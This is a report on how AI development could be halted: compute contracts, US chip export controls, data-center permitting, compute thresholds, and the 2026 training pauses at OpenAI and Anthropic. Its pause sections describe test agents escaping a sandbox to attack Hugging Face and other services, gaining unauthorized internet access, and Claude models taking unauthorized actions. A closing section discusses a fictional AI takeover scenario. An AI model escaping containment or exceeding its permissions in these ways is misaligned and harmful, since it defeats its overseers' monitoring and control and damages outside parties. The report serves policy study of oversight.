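A company that stops alone would also face falling demand over time. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage relatively quickly, while the company's own payments run for years. With competitors only a few months behind or ahead, customers could soon buy something better elsewhere, and fewer would want the product running on the freed chips. A stop by every leading developer would avoid this problem because customers would have no newer model to switch to, but it would also put a great deal of spare capacity on the market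 at once.

A company could also rent out its spare chips, if its contracts allow subletting. SpaceX already does something similar. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX says it was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of its sites while leasing capacity there and at another site to Anthropic. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the lease is worth nearly $45 billion over three years. There is clearly a market for compute that a developer doesn't need, but the likeliest tenants are other AI developers, so the company would recover its money by helping a competitor do the work it had stopped doing.

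None of these remedies helps much if customers are already using the dangerous model. Withdrawing it would immediately cut revenue and idle the chips that served it, though an older model might take over some of the work. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would continue, so the contracts probably make it harder to withdraw a successful model than to delay training the next one.

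## Government power over chips, land and electricity

Even a developer that has signed ten years of contracts still needs its chips made and its data center connected to the grid. Governments can block either one without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

Chips are a good target for government control because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

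Large data centers are also hard to hide. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment. A government could put one inside a mountain and run it on diesel generators, but by the supplement's rough calculation, 200,000 chips would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel a day. The supplement argues for shutting down AI development. The US government does not share that goal, but since 2022 it has relied on the same bottlenecks to limit China's access to chips.

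### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, responded with weaker versions that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later to cover them. It also extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From November 2023, Chinese-owned companies needed a license to receive the chips even at sites outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But Chinese developers could still rent time on chips owned by others abroad.

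The Biden administration tried to set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips in January 2025, in its last days in office. Most companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and allied governments had protested it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule now in force, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

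The same administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025, then reversed itself in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In January 2026 it went further and allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. BIS had presumed it would deny licenses for such chips, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that it now considers each application on its merits. Exporters must show that the computing power they ship to China will not exceed half of what they ship to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This loose limit would let China receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply of such chips.

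The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 instead restricts renting. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer that stayed under the threshold could not train a leading model at one site. Spreading the work over several connected sites wouldn't help, because linked data centers count as one.

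Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS thinks companies in those countries might pass chips on to China, but it makes an exception for US-based buyers. It formally abolishes most of the January 2025 rule, including a control on exports of model weights.

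BIS issued the rule, but its press release states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The bureau had shown little urgency about enforcing its existing rules, judging by its handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company.

Megaspeed has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). In 2024, Commerce Department investigators began examining whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. This account comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to *The New York Times* (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control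 inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have announced no charges.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of where US controls might go next, reports that Commerce also delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce acted on November 23, 2026, after press reports on Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, less than two weeks after removing him. The board explained that it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary critical of Nvidia. Huang has told Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws.

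The government therefore has the legal power to refuse chips, but an administration can undo its own limits as easily as it made them. A statute would be harder to reverse. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften chip provisions in the annual defense bill. They seem to be losing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the defense bill. One would ban the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

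### Whether the controls slowed China

Some of the best public evidence comes from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units on its buildings to estimate how much power its computers could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it held.

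They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their uncertainty range was 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the most likely explanation. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), another analysis for the research group Epoch AI, projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, and finds that export controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of catching up. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China.

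The November rule may already be affecting release schedules. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast dates from the week after the rule took effect, during the 90-day grace period.

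Its rival Z.AI is already late with a model it had planned to release in November. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The sources think the chip rule could delay the release until 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size. If that is true, the company already has a way to manage with less compute.

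A large advantage in compute has given the United States a fairly short lead. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts US computing capacity at about seven times China's and the lead of US developers at six to nine months. Nobody knows how long the lead would have been without export controls, and it could easily have been zero. But these figures are not evidence that controls on this scale can hold a determined country back for many years.

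Huang and others argue that tighter controls only push China to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium Group's projections partly support this in the long run. With strict enforcement, the US would have 12 times as much compute as China in 2027. By 2030, it could have 17 times as much if China struggles to make more chips, but only 5 times as much if China does well. The 2030 ratio would also be 5 with much looser controls and a struggling Chinese chip industry. China's chip production might therefore matter as much as US policy by the end of the decade.

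Even perfectly enforced export controls wouldn't stop scaling, because they limit who can get chips without limiting the total supply. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Some supporters of the controls want to slow China partly so that US developers can slow down too. So far, the controls have done much more to slow China than to help US developers slow down.

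### Permits, power and local opposition

Once a company has its chips, it needs a site with enough electricity to run them. In the United States, a city or county usually decides whether a company may build a data center on a particular piece of land. State or local agencies issue environmental permits, and a utility or grid operator decides when the site can have power. These bodies have the authority to refuse, but they aren't responsible for AI policy.

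Local opposition fairly often blocks or delays US data-center projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. These figures are for planned investment, which companies tend to overstate, and many of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

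Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of open land. A company can address these objections without training a smaller model. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer switched the design to air cooling and continued the project outside the city limits.

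State legislators have tried broader limits. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centers of 20 megawatts or more that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill. The bill would have given the state time to study how data centers affect its grid and environment, and it had little to do with dangerous AI.

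In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill that would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's harms, including job losses and higher electricity bills. The bill is unusual because it is partly meant to address the safety of AI itself. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 amid what Rhodium Group calls a growing backlash against data centers, so such bills may get further in 2027, though they would still need to survive a presidential veto.

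Companies sometimes start operating before regulators have had a chance to refuse. When Elon Musk's xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, the local grid couldn't supply enough power, so it brought in gas turbines. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center had aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site, none of which had an air permit. xAI maintained that temporary turbines didn't need one. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. By then the data center had been training models for months, and the county was deciding how much of an existing power plant to allow.

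Refusals can also send data centers across a border. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity, and developers built instead in Johor, a Malaysian state just across the water. Johor has since become one of the largest data-center hubs in Southeast Asia, and the US now requires a license for shipments of AI chips to Malaysia.

Local opposition therefore seems to affect where and when companies build more than how much they build. Power shortages may limit construction more, since a company can't get around them by winning a vote. But if power had become the main limit worldwide, chip sales would probably not still be growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, unless buyers are storing many chips they can't yet power.

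A national moratorium in the United States would be a much bigger obstacle than anything a county could do. But it would apply only to US land, so developers could move their chips to the Gulf or to Asia. Chip controls avoid this problem because the United States claims authority over advanced chips wherever they go. A government that wanted to stop scaling would probably need both a moratorium and chip controls.

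### What a deliberate halt would need

No government has used these powers to stop AI development as such. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what a government would need in order to stop it. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt.

If a dangerous model already existed, governments might have to control its further training, as well as the everyday use that *The Closing Window* warns about.

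Barnett and colleagues give 35 measures preliminary grades for how ready the technology is. They rate 15 as high, meaning that no technological hurdle remains; 12 as medium, meaning that they need significant work; and eight as low, meaning that no working prototype exists. The table lists some of the most important measures.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
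| Inspect data centers regularly | High |
| Shut down chip factories in a way that other countries can verify | High |
| Restrict or switch off chips at the level of a whole data center | High |
| Move AI chips into a small number of registered data centers | Medium |
| Restrict chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium |
| Build chips that can prove where they are | Low |
| Build chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low |
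| Monitor or restrict AI work through software | Low |

Most ready-to-use measures are blunt. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and have its power cut off. It would be much harder to let the data center keep serving hospitals and schools while making sure that nobody there was secretly training a new model. A government without good tools for detecting such training would have to choose between shutting down useful services and trusting the operator.

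Technical readiness also doesn't indicate whether an agency will act. Tracking shipments is in the top category for readiness, yet the Commerce Department took about two years to go from examining Megaspeed to blacklisting it.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. It has legal, tracking and hardware components, and they think it would fail if any one were missing. The legal part consists of export controls and limits on chip production. Tracking would need a global register of chips and checks by sellers on who their customers are. The hardware part includes chips that stop after a fixed number of operations, need a regularly renewed license to keep working, or can connect only to a fixed group of other chips.

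Export controls exist, though they have served a different purpose, and some sellers already check their customers, but there is no global register. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

The limit would be hard to set. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals for closer scrutiny of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or of training runs above 10^25 operations. A cluster just below the first figure could pass the second in about 28 hours at full speed, so a regulator would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Better algorithms also let developers train an equally capable model with less compute every year. The proposed remedy is for experts to lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before, so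 the regulator would always be reacting to a model that someone had already trained.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, which is to stop making advanced AI chips. Only dozens of factories make them, and rival countries could easily check that they had closed. Barnett and colleagues would prefer an agreement, but one country might be able to impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. They think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any control over existing chips or research. That seems optimistic, since existing chips would keep running and algorithms would keep improving.

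The effect of a production ban depends heavily on when it starts. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold will have been sold in the most recent 12 months. Starting a ban a year earlier would leave the world with only about 40 percent as much. The same growth would help a government that required built-in limits on every new chip, because most of the world's AI computing power would have them within a year. Older chips, including those in Colossus 2, would still lack them.

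## Starting, pausing and stopping a training run

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license for a training run, so a developer with working chips can decide on its own to start one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training twice because of concerns about safety or security. These pauses are the best evidence of what a company can stop at this stage. They covered different parts of the work, because training a model involves several activities, some of which have no definite start or end date.

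### Where a run begins and ends

A developer usually starts work on a new model by training a series of small test models and measuring their loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss falls predictably as compute and data increase. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that these patterns, called scaling laws, let a company roughly forecast a large model's performance before paying to train it. Scaling laws are less useful for safety, because models occasionally develop abilities that nobody predicted.

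Each test run is fairly cheap, but there are many of them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Stopping every final run would therefore have left most of OpenAI's research compute in use.

Pretraining is the part of training closest to a single event. It occupies a large cluster for months, so somebody has to reserve the chips and choose a starting date. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. Engineers can interrupt the run and resume it from a saved copy without losing much.

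Reinforcement learning has no such clear beginning. Developers build many separate environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts, and they keep adding and removing them. They can stop some environments and leave the rest running. They can also start from a model they pretrained long ago. GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released almost a year apart, had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

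Reinforcement learning used to take only a small share of training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train an existing model and about $294,000 to turn it into R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Six months later, xAI said it had used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. There seem to be no public breakdowns for the leading models of 2026, but it would be surprising if the share had gone back down.

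OpenAI's models suggest that a halt limited to pretraining could miss much of the progress in AI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score of any AI model on its capabilities index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 never to pretrain a stronger model than GPT-4, it could probably have kept the promise for most of those three years and still sold much better models.

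### What compute thresholds require

Lawmakers have tried to define large training runs by the number of computing operations they use. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must then evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

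California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days.

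These requirements are all paperwork, some of it useful, and no EU or California official has to approve a training run before it starts. The European Commission can fine a developer and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but that is a power over sales rather than training.

The thresholds are also low for current hardware. The table extends the earlier estimate to the EU's threshold and to a larger cluster. It again assumes that each chip averages 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second.

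| Cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (California) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 chips | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

A three-month run on a million chips would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 30 times California's threshold and 300 times the EU's. Almost all of the run would take place after it had passed both thresholds. A company planning such a run knows well in advance that it will pass them, so it could notify the Commission before starting, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

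Caputo instead objects that the thresholds assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs. He was writing in January 2025, when several leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest runs, and he thought pretraining might be reaching its limits. Using figures OpenAI has since published, Raschka (2026) concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it was not.

Caputo's worry about the later stages has held up better. He thinks regulators would have to stretch the EU's phrase "cumulative" training compute quite far to cover reasoning models, though the Act's introductory text does mention fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning after the original run. Neither law counts the compute that customers use when a finished model reasons at length. The thresholds identify reasonably well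 which companies must give the public some information, but they don't provide a way to stop a run.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies made all of these decisions themselves. The table has a separate entry for the large run that OpenAI held back in August, because OpenAI set a different condition for starting it.

| What the company paused | Trigger | Length | What continued | Condition for restarting |
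|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Security incident in July | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training, other research, customer products | Stronger defenses and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same incident, and signs that a new model was very good at hacking | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller runs and tests | More evidence of alignment from the smaller runs |
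| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and some security tests | Three incidents, disclosed in July | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Lower-risk environments | Real-time monitoring and stronger test environments |
| OpenAI: its most capable models | Incident on September 20 | Unclear, but training was resuming by October 23 | Work on less capable models | A confirmed fix and further attacks on its own defenses |
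| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher internal standard, with no incident | At least six weeks from November | Work on existing models | Satisfactory security and alignment in January |

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of four other services. OpenAI discovered this on July 20. It first stopped using its most advanced models in any research that involved running code or using tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

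The two-week pause in reinforcement learning began in late July. On August 7 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity rating in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to both the pause and this finding. When it was published, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move into more secure environments, and the company was moving safety research first.

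Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and customer products continued. The US government doesn't seem to have asked for the pause. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports.

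The new defenses may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute of the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If the compute available for monitored work were fixed, OpenAI could do only five-sixths as much of that work as before, which is equivalent to losing two months a year.

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced these defenses, an agent in another test got unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 and again paused the training of its most advanced models, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. This time the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether, as well as training them, an OpenAI safety lead said. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes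 how the company moved this work into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. Those models found further weaknesses. By then OpenAI was resuming frontier training.

Anthropic's first pause is more surprising. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

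Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. It did so after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests that deliberately left out some of their usual safeguards. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

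Strictly speaking, Anthropic's two statements are compatible. It had argued that more capable models did not in themselves require a pause, and it later said that it had stopped some environments to install monitoring and strengthen its defenses. But anyone who relied on the August statement would have thought that training was continuing normally. Outsiders learned about the stop only because the company decided to tell them.

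Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet specific security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This is closer to redirecting the work than anything OpenAI announced in August, though Anthropic clearly meant it to be temporary.

Anthropic announced its second pause, a pretraining delay, on November 30. No incident prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. ABC News reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic's stock rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't consider a six-week delay disastrous.

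A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one group of models and might have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had also moved researchers to safety work, which a company just waiting for its next run would have no reason to do. A third thought staff would expose a fake pause.

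A better reason to believe Anthropic is that it apparently disclosed the same delay in its prospectus. Shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so lying there would be much riskier than exaggerating in an essay. But the prospectus doesn't establish what the chips were doing during the delay. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check its cluster schedules to see whether a pretraining run had been due to start in November.

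### How the pauses do on the tests

Companies have now shown several times that they can stop training, in some cases within days, with no irreversible effect on the models. Pausing is easier than withdrawing a product because few outsiders depend on an unfinished model. But OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

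The triggers were much less satisfactory. Apart from Anthropic's November delay, each pause began only after a model had done something unauthorized on the internet. OpenAI had had some of the information since May, when its engineers noticed the first unauthorized traffic. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

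OpenAI has since adopted a more precise rule for individual jobs. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is probably the best stopping rule to come out of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI set it in advance, the people who act on it are close to the work, and when they are uncertain they stop instead of calling a meeting. But the rule depends on the monitor detecting the problem, and "expected to pause" is weaker than an obligation. It also covers only one activity. A team that stops one misbehaving agent in half an hour has no evident authority to cancel the whole training run.

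It is harder to tell who made the larger decisions. OpenAI's August post and Amodei's November essay both say only that "we" decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want a named person, as well as somebody outside the company who could object to a restart. Outside organizations analyzed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic arranged for one of them to review its own. But OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning in August on its own judgment, and the September incident suggests it was too confident in its new defenses.

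All of these were delays. There seems to be no public case of a leading developer permanently abandoning a training run because the model might be dangerous. OpenAI's hold on its largest run came closest, since it had no end date and required positive evidence of alignment. Amodei's condition for January also allows for a longer stop, but the company will decide for itself whether it has met that condition.

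### Six weeks and the pretraining record

How much a pause of a few weeks achieves depends on how fast the models are improving. On November 22, OpenAI released its pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, which are unusually good data on this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He published them because he wants developers to have a common measure of progress to use in safety standards.

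OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for loss. To calculate it, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores are equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent respectively. These small numerical differences separate an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics.

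*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest model, which the company hasn't released.

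At the newer rate, loss falls by about 0.018 in six weeks, an improvement that would have taken almost ten months at the older rate. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. A company now at 0.76 would cover roughly a quarter of the remaining distance in six weeks. These figures support Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in such a close race.

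But this calculation applies OpenAI's rate to a delay at Anthropic, and it assumes that the rate will continue. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. If so, the steep part of the line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. This seems at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration. The steeper line also rests on few data points, since the whole record contains only 13 models.

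The measurements could be misleading. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of text from its own codebase. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, though the blog doubts it.

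Even if loss is falling seven times faster, abilities may not be growing nearly that fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no such break in their trend. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis so far, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If the broader measures are the better guide, a six-week delay loses about six weeks of ordinary progress, and the comparison with ten months is meaningless.

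The record also can't show whether the pauses slowed anything down. OpenAI's summer pause affected reinforcement learning, which doesn't change pretraining loss. Anthropic delayed a model that it won't start pretraining until January 2027 at the earliest. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's own loss curve, so it may eventually be possible to see whether the next model arrives late. Even then, nobody will know how good the model would have been without the delay. Anthropic's researchers can use the extra weeks to find better ways of training it, which might make up some of the lost time.

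Pachocki would like companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, with each company promising not to go past a limit until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would account for better algorithms, because loss falls when a developer uses one to train a stronger model with the same amount of compute. Engineers also measure loss throughout pretraining, so in principle they could stop a run partway through when it reached the limit.

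Choosing the limit would be difficult. Small test runs help a company predict the loss of its next model, but not which dangerous abilities will appear at that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advocates stopping AI development, said after seeing OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where. Companies also use different data and divide text differently, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI might not be comparable to the same loss at Anthropic. A regulator would need its own test set and access to every company's unfinished models.

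Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, as Lorica explains in his account of the proposal. The 2026 incidents that led to pauses all involved models in later training or testing, so a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to do more of the work that caused those incidents.

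## Using a new model inside the company

A new model becomes useful to its developer well before customers can buy it. Someone has to decide when staff may start using it and for what purposes, and this decision may matter more than the later decision to release it.

The main reason to treat internal use as a decision point is recursive self-improvement. A company could use each new model to build the next one sooner, and repeat this several times without releasing anything.

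A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

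The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But even the 1.4 figure would shorten a ten-month project to about seven months.

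Outsiders may also not know that a model exists. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two internal models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi. One was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even within the company. The other was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that waiting to act until a model capable of taking over is released will probably be too late. The group, which forecasts AI development, illustrates this with its fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which a model fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with its own goals. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to the successor, more than two years before one of its descendants kills everyone.

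A scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is. Release is still the bigger decision for harms that need many users, such as fraud. But a model would need access to the researchers' computers, not customers, to sabotage AI research.

### The decisions involved

A company can start using a new model internally in stages. The table lists them in a plausible order, though companies may combine some of them.

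| Decision | What it allows | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| First access | A few researchers test the model in isolation | Nobody learns how the model behaves |
| Wider use | Staff across the company use it for code and analysis | Staff keep using the previous model |
| More permissions | The model works unattended and can reach internal systems | People do or approve more of the work |
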